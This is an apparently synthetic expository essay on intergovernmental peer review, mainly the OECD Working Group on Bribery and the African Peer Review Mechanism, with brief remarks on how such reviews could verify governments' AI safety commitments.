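# Peer review between governments as a way to verify AI safety commitments

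## How governments review one another

Peer review between governments is the periodic examination of one state's record by officials or experts from other states, ending in findings and recommendations. Governments use it to check one another's promises on foreign bribery, tax, money laundering, development aid, trade, human rights and nuclear safety. The state under examination is called the reviewed state, the people who examine it on behalf of the others are the examiners, and the resulting document is the country report. No judge or police force enforces the recommendations, and a government may ignore those it dislikes.

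Governments also need to check one another's promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an overview of ways to check compliance with rules on AI, argues that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put them at a disadvantage.

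### What counts as peer review

Much of the literature takes its definition of peer review from Fabrizio Pagani, who analysed the practice in 2002 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Pagani called it a "systematic examination and assessment" of a state's performance by other states, meant to help it improve its policies and meet agreed standards. Carraro and Jongen (2020), in *Background paper on peer review in financial integrity matters*, list what Pagani thought every such review must have: a decision or treaty clause that authorises it, a standard to measure the state against, designated examiners and a set procedure. They distinguish peer review, whose recommendations are always voluntary, from the binding rulings of international courts, and also from the work of the UN's human rights treaty bodies, which consist of independent experts rather than examiners acting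 for governments.

Pagani's fuller wording, reproduced in Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, adds that the examination is non-adversarial and relies heavily on mutual trust. *Lessons from the Peer Review Mechanism* (2011), a briefing by the UNCSD Secretariat, says that peer review is not a compliance mechanism but that it can promote compliance. This distinction seems too strong, because examiners in the OECD's anti-bribery review ask whether prosecutors have opened cases, which is a question about compliance in the ordinary sense. The briefing's view that peer review is not a substitute for formal verification is more convincing, because examiners depend heavily on what people in the reviewed state tell them.

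### Four ways to check a promise

Self-reporting is the cheapest method. A government fills in a questionnaire, and other states learn which laws it has passed and what it is willing to state officially, but not anything it has good reason to hide. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale-catch figures to appear to be within the international quotas.

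Peer review usually starts from the same questionnaire, but examiners can then ask follow-up questions. They can read the statutes, ask how many investigations are open, and, where the rules let them meet companies and civil society groups, compare the government's answers with what those groups say. This is enough to verify laws and institutions and, with some cooperation, the record of enforcement. However, examiners have no power to search, and they cannot get facts from the government that it does not have.

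Inspections by an international agency cover a narrower range of facts in more depth. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the IAEA supplements countries' reports with visits to nuclear plants and interviews with scientists and employees. Inspectors can confirm that equipment or material is where a government declared it to be, but they may miss undeclared sites, and they would not learn whether a national regulator does its job well by counting machines in a data centre. Governments also resist the intrusion, and Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years.

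The agreements the superpowers reached in the early 1970s relied on technical monitoring: satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. These tools require little goodwill from the state being observed. They work well for missile silos and explosions but poorly for anything that leaves no physical trace, such as a prosecutor's decision to drop a case. For AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but suggest that physical access to data centres can often replace them.

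In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) rank monitoring by intrusiveness, from self-reporting, through reviews of whether a jurisdiction has adopted and enforces good rules, to detecting and inspecting large data centres. More intrusive monitoring gives better evidence, but they warn that it may be harder to get states to agree to it. Peer review is in the less intrusive half of that range, which helps explain why so many governments have accepted it.

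### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

Implementation means passing the laws and creating the bodies that a commitment requires. Compliance means acting as the commitment requires, which a government can fail to do even after implementing it. Effectiveness means reducing the problem that the commitment was meant to solve, which compliance does not guarantee.

In the case of bribery, a state implements its promise by making it a crime for its companies to bribe officials abroad. If a newspaper then reports that one of its construction firms paid a foreign minister for a road contract, the state complies by investigating, and by charging the firm if the evidence supports it. The promise is effective only if companies pay fewer bribes, which is very hard to observe because neither party to a bribe reports it.

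Suppose a government promises other governments that developers on its territory will test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. It implements the promise by passing a testing law and giving a regulator the staff to apply it. It complies when the regulator obtains the test results, reads them and acts against any developer that skipped the tests. The promise is effective if fewer dangerous models reach the public. Even if the regulator does everything asked of it, the promise could be ineffective because the tests might miss a dangerous capability.

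Adopting a rule, complying with it and achieving its purpose do not always go together. Carraro and Jongen describe "mock compliance", in which states adopt the form of a rule without the substance, and they therefore recommend reviews that look beyond the written law. Raustiala uses whaling as an example of compliance with little effect. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect and behaviour hardly changed. Rules can also have an effect without full compliance. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, yet its days above the ozone limit fell from about 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Some former Soviet states complied with environmental treaties by accident, when their economies collapsed and pollution fell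 with output.

Raustiala himself uses "effectiveness" more modestly, to mean observable and desired changes in behaviour, because many other forces act on the underlying problem. Under either meaning, a compliance rate is nearly useless without an estimate of what states would have done anyway. For example, a country where every developer already tested its frontier models would fully comply with a promise to run the same tests.

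### Why states keep promises

The political scientist Hortense Jongen studied the OECD's anti-bribery review through a survey and interviews. In *How can we make sure states do not only sign international anticorruption agreements*, Jongen identifies three ways a review could change what a government does without sanctions. It can create transparency about what states do, organise pressure from other governments and the public, and promote learning. Which of these helps depends on why a state is failing to comply, and theories of compliance differ on the reasons.

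The enforcement school holds that states weigh what they stand to gain and lose. On this view, a government that shields its exporters from prosecution does so deliberately, and a training course will not change its mind. Pressure might, by giving the government more to lose if it fails to prosecute. Transparency has to come first, since nobody can press a government over conduct they do not know about.

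The management school, whose best-known advocates are the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, regards most non-compliance as unintended, because the treaty was ambiguous, the state lacked money or skilled staff, or circumstances changed beyond its control. Learning remedies the first two problems, since examiners can explain what the rule requires and pass on what worked elsewhere. Pressure may only embarrass a government that has no trained investigators.

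Finally, constructivists argue that states follow rules they regard as legitimate. In this view, if officials see bribes as a normal cost of business abroad, the problem is their beliefs, which change slowly as they meet foreign colleagues year after year and come to share their standards. On bribery and other issues, transparency can also reassure a government that is willing to enforce the rules but suspects it is the only one doing so.

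Jongen treats the three theories as complementary, which seems right for diagnosis, but they conflict over what to expect from a review without penalties. The management school points out that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement has contributed little to this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this with a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. They argue that what matters is the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

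The evidence from Downs and colleagues is suggestive. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation nearly automatic under the new World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas they had authorised sanctions only once under its predecessor. But they rely on a fairly small number of cases and admit exceptions. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons cut warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. They attribute this to the Soviet political system disappearing at the time, but they offer that explanation after the fact.

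### Two states and one rule

A small example shows what a review must achieve if the enforcement school is right. Two states, A and B, have each promised to enforce a rule on their own companies, and each can either enforce it or be lax. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B enforces | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B enforces, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by enforcing. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by enforcing. A gains 1 by being lax in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had enforced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

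Now add a review that exposes a lax state with probability p, and let exposure cost that state an amount c in embarrassment, lost business or anything else it minds. Laxity is now worth 4 − pc if the other state enforces and 1 − pc if it does not. Enforcement is better when 3 > 4 − pc and when 0 > 1 − pc. Both conditions reduce to

pc > 1.

A review that catches half of all lax states therefore needs the loss from exposure, c, to be above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs it to be above 10. Both states stay lax if exposure is certain but harmless, or if it would be ruinous but never happens, because pc is zero in either case.

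The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, had both defects. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who judged that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. The Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than announced.

Chayes and Chayes would object that discovery can deter cheating without any sanction, because it removes the benefit. Suppose, in the example, that B notices A's laxity and becomes lax in turn. A's payoff then drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, so A does better by enforcing once p exceeds one third. Discovery deters A in this way only if B was enforcing to begin with and can react in time. If both states are already lax, neither loses anything by being discovered.

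The condition is harder to meet in two cases. If examiners also condemn states that do enforce, with probability q, it becomes (p − q)c > 1, so a review that condemns enforcing states as often as lax ones has no effect, however harsh it is. If the payoff for being the only lax state rises from 4 to 5, pc must exceed 2 before enforcement is the better choice whatever the other state does. Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of tariff cuts. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain one much above 37 percent. A government that expects a decisive lead from letting its AI developers skip safety tests is plausibly more tempted than one protecting a few export contracts.

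### The main systems, and two worth comparing

Governments have built many such reviews. The most important are these:

- The OECD's economic surveys, its longest-standing peer review, examine members' economic policies.
- The OECD's Development Assistance Committee examines each member's foreign aid about once every five years, by the OECD's account.
- The OECD Working Group on Bribery reviews parties to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, including whether they investigate and prosecute.
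- Under the UN Convention against Corruption, two states review a third and settle the text of the report with it.
- The Financial Action Task Force and its nine regional counterparts rate more than 200 jurisdictions on their defences against money laundering and terrorist financing.
- The Global Forum on tax transparency checks whether jurisdictions exchange information with foreign tax authorities.
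- The WTO reviews the trade policies of all its members, the largest traders most often.
- The UN's Universal Periodic Review covers, in principle, the human rights record of every UN member.
- The IAEA sends teams of foreign regulators to assess how a state regulates nuclear safety, if the state volunteers.
- The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM), founded in 2003, examines how member states of the African Union govern themselves, if they choose to join.

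The anti-bribery and African reviews differ in whether members may decline review and in how much the review covers. Article 12 of the Anti-Bribery Convention commits the parties to a programme of systematic follow-up, as Bao and Hall explain, so a state that joins the convention also accepts review. The APRM binds only African Union members that sign a separate memorandum, which 30 had done by 2011. The Working Group deals with a single crime, while the APRM covers political, economic and corporate governance as well as social and economic development. The UNCSD Secretariat counted 183 indicators in the APRM's 88-page self-assessment questionnaire.

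This comparison cannot by itself show which feature produced a difference in results, because the compulsory review is also the narrow one and its members are on the whole much richer. But governments that wanted to review one another's AI commitments would face the same two choices. They could limit a review to something like pre-release testing or extend it to everything a state does about AI, and they could require it of every party to an agreement or make it voluntary.

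## The anti-bribery and African reviews, step by step

The OECD's web page *Working Group on Bribery* lists 46 parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention: all 38 OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. Their delegates meet four times a year in Paris. In April 2022, in response to Russia's war against Ukraine, the OECD's governing council suspended Russia from everything the Working Group does except monitoring under the convention, so Russia is still subject to review.

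The OECD (2024) divides the review into successive phases. In Phase 1, examiners judge whether the state's laws meet the convention's standard. In Phase 2, they visit the country and look at the police, prosecutors and other bodies that must apply those laws. Phase 3, which the group designed in 2009, is shorter. Examiners return to the weaknesses they found in Phase 2, look at any changes in the law and study the state's enforcement. Phase 4 began in 2016 and is scheduled to run until 2026. It concentrates on enforcement and on whatever the state left undone after Phase 3.

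The order is sensible because a prosecutor cannot charge a company under a law that parliament has not passed. The reviews have therefore moved from implementation towards compliance. No phase measures effectiveness directly, although examiners ask companies and civil society groups whether the law has changed how firms behave.

### From questionnaire to published report

The OECD (2023) sets out the rules for Phase 4 in a monitoring guide. The reviewed state first answers two questionnaires, a standard one for every party and a supplementary one about its own circumstances. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, also asks the other parties about their experience of cooperating with the state on foreign bribery, and it invites written submissions from the public. The other parties' replies are useful because the reviewed state does not control them. For example, a foreign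 prosecutor has good reason to report that the state did not answer a request for bank records.

Two other parties act as lead examiners, and each normally sends two experts. Where possible, one of the two countries has a legal system similar to the reviewed state's, and one took part in its previous review. The examining governments choose their own experts but should aim to include a law enforcement official with experience of corruption cases. Every party examines two others in each cycle. Examiners know their own country will also be reviewed, which could make them fairer or more lenient.

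The examiners spend two to four days in the country. They meet ministries, prosecutors, judges and members of parliament, and hold sessions with companies and civil society groups. The reviewed state must make available every official they ask to see, but it does not have to disclose anything that its own laws protect. Its representatives may sit in on the sessions with outsiders, though they should not intervene. A company lawyer may well hesitate to criticise the government in front of them. Officials discuss real cases in confidence so that the examiners can see how investigators work and where they get stuck. The report leaves out confidential details and anything about open cases.

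The Secretariat then drafts a report that incorporates the lead examiners' views, and the reviewed state sends corrections. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the Secretariat about a recommendation, the draft must note the disagreement so that the whole Working Group can settle it. Delegates receive the draft at least three weeks before they meet.

The Working Group reads the report three times in private. At the first reading, delegates debate the substance. At the second, they discuss the recommendations and the press release, and decide whether to take any extra measures against the reviewed state. At the third, they adopt the report. Between readings, the examiners and the state meet separately to work through their disagreements. The OECD says the secrecy makes the evaluation franker.

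The Secretariat publishes the report and a press release as soon as possible afterwards. Within two months, the reviewed state must put at least the summary, the recommendations and the press release on a government website in a national language. Otherwise, a report in English or French would have little chance of reaching voters in many of the reviewed countries.

### Consensus minus one

The Working Group adopts country reports by consensus minus one, which means the reviewed state cannot block its own report, though it can insist that the report include its objections. The same rule governs every part of a Phase 4 evaluation, so a state cannot veto a repeat review of itself either. Other decisions, such as whether to admit a new member, require ordinary consensus.

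Consensus minus one removes the veto that a reviewed state would have over its own report under ordinary consensus. The states with the worst records would have the most reason to use that veto. But any of the other 45 parties could in principle still hold up the report, so a reviewed state needs only one ally willing to object on its behalf. The three readings also give the reviewed state time to bargain over the wording, so it may be able to soften a report that it cannot block on its own.

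### How the group grades follow-up

The state has 24 months to report in writing on every recommendation and must explain anything it has not done. The lead examiners propose a grade for each recommendation, and the Working Group decides whether the state has implemented it fully, partially or not at all. "Implemented" here means that the state did what the group recommended, which could be anything from passing a law to publishing statistics.

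In the review of the United States, for example, the Working Group adopted its Phase 4 report in October 2020, with nine recommendations. Two years later, examiners from Argentina and the United Kingdom, including a lawyer from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, assessed what the American authorities had done. The group concluded in its follow-up report (OECD, 2022) that the United States had fully implemented five recommendations, partially implemented three and not implemented one.

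The one failure was on the group's recommendation that the United States impose anti-money-laundering duties on lawyers, accountants and firms that set up trusts and companies. The House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2022 that would reportedly have allowed such duties for at least some of them, but the Senate had not passed it. The group gives no credit until a law is in force.

The group graded much more generously where it had worded a recommendation softly. It had invited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to consider whether to consolidate its policies for encouraging cooperation in foreign bribery cases. The SEC considered the idea and decided not to change anything for the time being, and the group graded the recommendation as fully implemented.

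The group had also asked the authorities to summarize, as far as possible, how they detect foreign bribery. The Justice Department supplied a summary, but the SEC refused for fear of exposing whistleblowers. The group accepted the department's summary for both agencies after the two agreed that their sources were largely similar. It also gave the top rating on two other recommendations but converted them into issues that it would continue to follow.

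A partial grade could also cover two agencies that had made different amounts of progress. On companies that reoffend, the Justice Department had told prosecutors to consider all of a company's past misconduct. The SEC had highlighted one company's earlier offence when it penalised the company again, but did not explain how that offence affected the penalty.

A score of five out of nine is therefore a poor measure of how well the United States complies with the convention. Over the same two years, the Justice Department resolved cases involving at least 11 companies, which agreed to pay at least $4.7 billion in penalties to American and other authorities, and the Working Group confirmed the country's leading role in enforcement. A state with no prosecutions could score higher if it had received easier recommendations. The wording of recommendations would matter just as much in a review of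 AI commitments, because a government can satisfy a recommendation to "consider requiring" safety tests by holding a meeting, without requiring any.

### Measures against states that do not improve

If a state fails to act on a central recommendation, the Working Group requires further reports by a fixed date. It can also impose a repeat review, called "4bis" in this phase. The usual reason is inadequate implementation of the convention, but the group can also order one if poor attendance at the visit kept the examiners from reaching a judgement. A repeat review follows the same procedure as the original and focuses on the most serious failings. It may include a second visit to the country, which the OECD treats as an extraordinary measure.

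For states that still do not improve, the OECD lists eleven possible measures:

- The state reports more often, at every meeting if necessary.
- A small group of members supervises its progress.
- The chair of the Working Group writes to the responsible ministers.
- The state's ambassador attends a meeting to discuss the failings.
- The state drafts an action plan, which the group assesses.
- A technical mission visits to discuss solutions with officials.
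- A high-level mission, usually including the chair and several heads of delegation, meets ministers.
- The group issues a public statement of concern.
- The group warns publicly that companies from the state may deserve closer checks, known as enhanced due diligence.
- The group adds a neglected recommendation to an online list of high priorities.
- The group publicly suspends the state from moving to the next phase.

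The group may skip steps in this escalation, change their order or invent new ones. Most of the steps make exposure more damaging by bringing the criticism to more senior people or a wider audience. The due diligence warning is the most clearly financial measure, because closer checks by banks and trading partners make business slower and more expensive for the country's companies. The group must first warn the state in private, which gives the government a last chance to act before its companies suffer.

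When the OECD suspends a state from the next phase, it keeps that state under the monitoring of its last phase. Otherwise, a government that dislikes being reviewed might be glad to miss a round. The list includes no fines, trade restrictions or expulsion.

### Joining the African mechanism

Somalia joined the APRM in early 2026, when its president signed the memorandum of understanding at a summit in Addis Ababa. This brought the membership to 45 of the African Union's 55 states, according to the Somali foreign ministry's *Somalia becomes the 45th Member State to accede to the African Peer Review Mechanism*.

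The African Union's *Statute of the African Peer Review Mechanism* (2016) commits governments that join to submit to periodic reviews and implement the recommendations. The first review takes place within 18 months of joining and later ones every two to four years, according to the African Union's 2016 overview, *African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM)*.

Governments have not kept to that timetable. Even at the slowest permitted pace, a state that joined in 2003 should have had its fifth review by 2021. The Namibia Economist's *Premier homegrown, African good governance tool, APRM celebrates 20 years* reported in 2023 that 26 of the 43 members had completed a first review and only five had completed a second. Joining is formally voluntary, and members also seem able in practice to choose when they are reviewed.

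### From self-assessment to the heads of state

The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) grew out of a programme called the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), whose *African Peer Review Mechanism Organisation and Processes* (2003) divides a review into five stages.

Under the timetable, Somalia's first review is due by about August 2027. The government would begin by assessing itself. Most states set up a national commission or governing council for this and bring in research institutes, which collect evidence and consult the public. The government then drafts a National Programme of Action, a plan of reforms to fix the problems found in the self-assessment.

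Meanwhile, the APRM's secretariat compiles a background paper from official documents and the reports of international bodies, and writes a second paper on the country's main challenges. The 2003 procedures also assign technical assessments to outside institutions, with economic management going to the UN Economic Commission for Africa and banking and financial standards to the African Development Bank. The examiners therefore do not have to rely on the government's initial account of its own record.

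A review mission then visits the country. Its members are experts whom the APRM selects for that visit, whereas the Working Group's examiners come from two governments. The experts consult officials, members of parliament, political parties, businesses, trade unions, journalists, academics and rural communities. Their main task is to judge whether the draft Programme of Action would deal with the country's problems and, if not, how to strengthen it. They write a report, discuss it with the government and attach the government's response.

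The report goes next to the Panel of Eminent Persons, five to nine distinguished Africans who oversee the reviews and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The 2016 statute forbids them to take instructions from any authority outside the Forum, the committee of heads of state and government of the participating countries. The exception for the Forum matters because the Panel reviews its members' countries. The Forum also appoints the Panel's members and can dismiss them for non-performance, misconduct or a conflict of interest. Yoweri Museveni, the president of Uganda, chaired the Forum when the Panel held its 114th meeting in April 2026, according to the Nile Post's *Africa Revives Governance Push as APRM Panel Gets New Leadership* (2026). Uganda had been reviewed twice by then.

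The Panel sends the report to the Forum with its recommendations, and the presidents and prime ministers discuss it among themselves. Gruzd (2014), in *The African Peer Review Mechanism*, describes this as the world's only system in which national leaders regularly meet to discuss how their countries are governed and hold one another accountable as equals. A president can commit a whole government, unlike a delegate from a justice ministry. But a president also has more to protect in relations with a neighbour, such as trade and border security, and less time to read a long report.

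The 2003 procedures have no equivalent of consensus minus one. They let the Forum write its own rules of procedure and do not exclude the reviewed state's leader from the decision to adopt the report.

After the discussion, the chair tells the reviewed government what the Forum decided. The APRM then presents the report publicly to bodies such as the Pan-African Parliament and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Under the founding rules, this happens six months after the leaders have considered the report, so publication is slower than at the OECD.

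### The National Programme of Action

The Programme of Action links the review to what the government does next. Under NEPAD's procedures, the review team must recommend specific measures in enough detail for the government to add them to its programme with deadlines, and estimate the money and staff they would need. The government then revises and carries out the programme. A monitoring body prepares an annual progress report for the Forum, and the secretariat follows progress and helps with training and fundraising.

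The Working Group writes the recommendations and then grades the state on each of them, whereas in the APRM the government writes the first draft of the plan it will later report against. Officials may take more interest in a plan that is their own and has a budget. But a government can fill the plan with projects it already intended to carry out, and then report good progress without having changed course. The review team can object while the plan is still a draft, so a lot depends on how firmly it does so.

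If a government is making an effort, the other APRM members should help it and persuade donors to do the same. If it refuses to act, they should first try dialogue and offer assistance. As a last resort, the founding rules allow them to give notice that they will take "appropriate measures" by a certain date, but do not define those measures. By contrast, a government that ignores a Working Group report can look up the possible consequences.

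### Targeted reviews and a wider mandate

The APRM also carries out reviews outside the regular cycle. A member can request one, and the heads of state can ask for one if a country shows signs of a political or economic crisis. More recently, governments have been able to choose a targeted review, which covers a single subject. *Assessing the Implications of the APRM's Expanded Mandate* (Semela, 2021) gives examples including decentralisation in Djibouti, youth unemployment in Namibia and Sierra Leone's response to COVID-19. In May 2026 the APRM sent a mission to Seychelles to review its education system, and the APRM has been recruiting consultants for a targeted review of Kenya.

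Semela sees these narrow reviews as a way to involve governments that are reluctant to undergo a full one. That seems right, and a narrow subject also makes the work more manageable. But a government with a bad record on elections could avoid scrutiny of that record by asking for a review of its schools instead. States reviewing one another's AI policies would have the same problem if each could choose which part of its policy the others examined.

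The mechanism's other duties have grown too. In January 2018 the African Union's assembly told the APRM to act as an early warning tool for conflict and urged every member of the union to join by 2023, a target still unmet when Somalia signed. In 2019 the assembly told the APRM to produce a report on African governance every two years. The early warning work continues, and according to the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), the council and the APRM held their fifth joint retreat, on governance and preventive diplomacy, in April 2026. The APRM has also added two subjects, resilience to disasters and e-governance, to its original four.

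Some critics say that all this distracts the APRM from country reviews. Semela doubts that it has slowed the reviews, since 17 countries had a first review between 2003 and 2013 and the APRM completed ten reviews between 2017 and 2020. That is an increase from about one and a half reviews a year to two and a half. However, the increase is smaller than it looks if any of the ten were targeted reviews, which are much narrower.

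The table compares the two systems as their rules describe them.

| | Working Group | APRM |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Bribery of foreign officials | Political, economic and corporate governance, and social and economic development; a single subject in a targeted review |
| **Obligation** | Compulsory for all 46 parties to the convention | Voluntary to join; 45 members, which undertake to accept periodic review |
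| **Who judges** | Experts from two other parties examine the state, and all parties adopt the report | Independent experts examine the state, the Panel of Eminent Persons makes recommendations, and heads of state adopt the report |
| **Veto** | None for the reviewed state, under consensus minus one | No equivalent rule in the 2003 procedures |
| **Publication** | As soon as possible after adoption, with a press release and a translated summary | Public presentation to African Union bodies six months after the leaders' discussion |
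| **Follow-up** | Written report within 24 months, with a grade for each recommendation | Annual progress reports on the National Programme of Action |
| **Consequences** | Extra reports, repeat reviews, missions to ministers, public statements and due diligence warnings | Dialogue and assistance, then undefined "appropriate measures" as a last resort |

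## What the anti-bribery review changed

The Working Group has had the most success in pressing governments to change their laws. Prosecutions have also increased, but about a third of the parties to the convention have never punished anyone. It is hardest to establish whether companies pay fewer bribes, partly because firms from countries outside the convention seem to have paid more.

### Twelve years to a British law

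Britain ratified the convention in December 1998 with bribery statutes dating from 1889 and 1906. A year later, in Phase 1, the Working Group objected that British law covered only bribes to British officials. The government insisted that the law already covered bribes to foreign officials, but amended it in 2001 to make this explicit.

The amendment left the old offences otherwise unchanged. The 1906 Act treated bribery as the corruption of an agent in the affairs of a principal, such as an employer, so a company might defend itself by arguing that the principal had consented to the payment. In 2002 the group asked for a single comprehensive statute. The government published a draft bill the next year, and a parliamentary committee sharply criticised it. Ministers promised a revised bill but never produced one, and in December 2005 they opened another consultation.

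A year later, Britain's Serious Fraud Office ended its investigation of the arms company BAE Systems over Al Yamamah, a major defence contract with Saudi Arabia. The government cited national and international security. Article 5 of the convention forbids prosecutors from considering the national economic interest, and the Working Group doubted that the decision was consistent with the convention. In March 2007 the group ordered a repeat review, which the OECD said would cover the unreformed law and the questions the BAE case had raised.

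The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the country report from that review, shows how much the examiners depended on luck. They came from Canada and France and sent the government 125 questions. The government left many unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah, the most important case in the review. Two campaign groups had gone to court to challenge the decision to drop that case. They eventually lost in the House of Lords, but the litigation forced the government to disclose documents from the time, which the examiners used to fill many of the gaps.

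The Working Group adopted the report in October 2008 and said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It asked Britain for a written report on its legislation every quarter. According to the OECD's announcement, it also warned that uncertainty about the law might oblige business partners and development banks to make extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. A House of Lords committee later judged the Act an example to other countries, according to the UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019).

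Judging by the dates, the BAE scandal probably deserves more of the credit than the review. In the seven years before the scandal, the group's recommendations produced one narrow amendment, while the new statute came less than four years after it. Similarly, Germany began to prosecute more after a scandal at the engineering company Siemens.

The Bribery Act rewrote Britain's bribery offences, which the Working Group had been criticising since 1999. The BAE scandal alone does not explain that change, because the public was angry about a decision to stop an investigation on security grounds, and a better definition of bribery would not have prevented that decision. In its repeat review, the group used its inquiry into the BAE affair to press its older complaint about the law.

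The government also seems to have acted when it had to report to the Working Group. In March 2007, a year after its consultation had closed and shortly before its report was due, it referred the reform to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews English law. But the Commission had already called the bribery laws uncertain and inconsistent in 1998, before the first OECD review, so Britain might eventually have reformed them without foreign pressure.

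A threat to blacklist British companies, which some accounts credit for the Bribery Act, probably came too late to explain it. *The UK Bribery Act 2010 and Accompanying Guidance* (Rose, 2012) cites January 2011 press reports of a blacklist. By then Parliament had passed the Act and the government was delaying its entry into force. The threat may have shortened that delay, since the Act took effect on 1 July 2011. Only the milder warning about extra checks, in 2008, came early enough to influence the decision to legislate.

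The most likely explanation is that the review kept the reform on the agenda and shaped its content, while the scandal made further delay too embarrassing. Influencing the reform was an achievement for a body without binding powers, but the reform took more than a decade in a rich democracy with an active press and independent courts. The group also failed to revive the BAE investigation. BAE reached a plea agreement in March 2010, but with American prosecutors.

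### Prosecutions since 1999

In January 2026 the OECD published figures that the parties had supplied for the years up to the end of 2024. In criminal proceedings, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery. They had imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind.

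New criminal sanctions against individuals have fallen from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year since. Much of the recent growth comes from cases against companies. The OECD thinks this reflects wider use of settlements, in which a company accepts penalties without a trial.

These totals are hard to compare with older ones. The new figures separate foreign bribery from related offences such as false accounting and money laundering, for which the parties had punished at least 96 individuals and 128 companies by the end of 2024. They also separate criminal sanctions from administrative and civil ones. A total that combined these categories would be higher even without more enforcement. Adding the new figures together might also count a company twice if a court punished it for both bribery and false accounting.

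The count of inactive countries has a similar problem. An earlier OECD publication found that 21 of 44 parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case. The more recent figure of 16 is the number of parties that have never reported a sanction, which is a slightly different test, and the membership has changed. Some countries have probably begun to enforce the law, but the two figures don't show that exactly five have.

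Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, rates how actively each country enforces the convention. It counted seven active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and two (the United States and Switzerland) in 2022. The ratings are not entirely stable, though. Japan and South Korea went from moderate enforcement in 2012 to none in 2013, while the organisation was changing its method.

Sanctions are evidence that a state is complying with the convention, which requires states to enforce their laws, but they are a poor guide to how well it reduces bribery. A country may report few convictions because its companies are honest or because its prosecutors are idle. AI commitments would present the same problem, since a regulator that looked harder for skipped safety tests would probably report more of them.

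### The delegates' view

Jongen's survey and interviews help explain why so much criticism has produced such uneven enforcement. In 2015 Jongen sent an online questionnaire to 192 people, nearly all the national delegates and OECD staff who took part in the Working Group. Seventy-four replied, 66 of them delegates. Jongen also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020.

The respondents thought the review worked well as a process. About 84 percent agreed that without the group it would be difficult to learn what other countries were doing about foreign bribery. About 76 percent thought the review exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, but only 51 percent thought it exerted public pressure to that degree. Nine in ten of the delegates who answered the question felt pressure to carry out the group's recommendations.

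In the interviews, delegates explained why this pressure often fails to produce prosecutions. The people who feel it usually work for a justice ministry or a prosecution service. A finance ministry whose cooperation is essential may have sent nobody to Paris and may hardly notice a bad report. Delegates dreaded a repeat review because it would take up so much of their colleagues' time, and the threat of one sometimes prompted at least minimal reforms. But one delegate told the government about a negative report and got almost no reaction. Several said foreign bribery was a low political priority and therefore had few investigators and little money.

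These answers support the enforcement school more than the management school. None of the interviewed delegates found the convention's obligations unclear. Many complained about a shortage of resources, but governments decide how much to spend. Delegates valued the training and contacts, but these were useful mainly in countries that already wanted to prosecute.

The survey is much better evidence of what happens inside the Working Group than of what happens after delegates go home. Delegates' perceptions cannot show that the review caused a reform. A delegate may feel great pressure while the government does nothing, or may credit the group with a law that ministers had already planned. More than 60 percent of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have been the most committed. Jongen also did not survey ministers, companies or journalists, who are outside the meetings but strongly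 influence whether the pressure works.

### Measuring bribes in Vietnam

To find out whether firms behave differently, researchers need a measure of bribery that does not depend on prosecutions or confessions. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used an annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. Vietnam suited this because firms from signatories, mainly Japan and South Korea, operated there alongside firms from non-signatories, mainly Taiwan, China and Singapore.

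Asking firms about bribery directly would have been misleading, because firms that face prosecution at home have good reason to keep quiet, and their silence would have looked like a fall in bribery. After Phase 3 began in 2010, the share of firms from signatory countries that refused to answer one such question rose from about 26 percent to 33 percent.

Jensen and Malesky used a list experiment instead. They gave a random half of the firms a list of three ordinary ways to get through business registration: following the instructions on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for an already registered partner. The other half received the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each firm reported only how many items applied to it, so nobody could tell whether a particular firm had paid a bribe.

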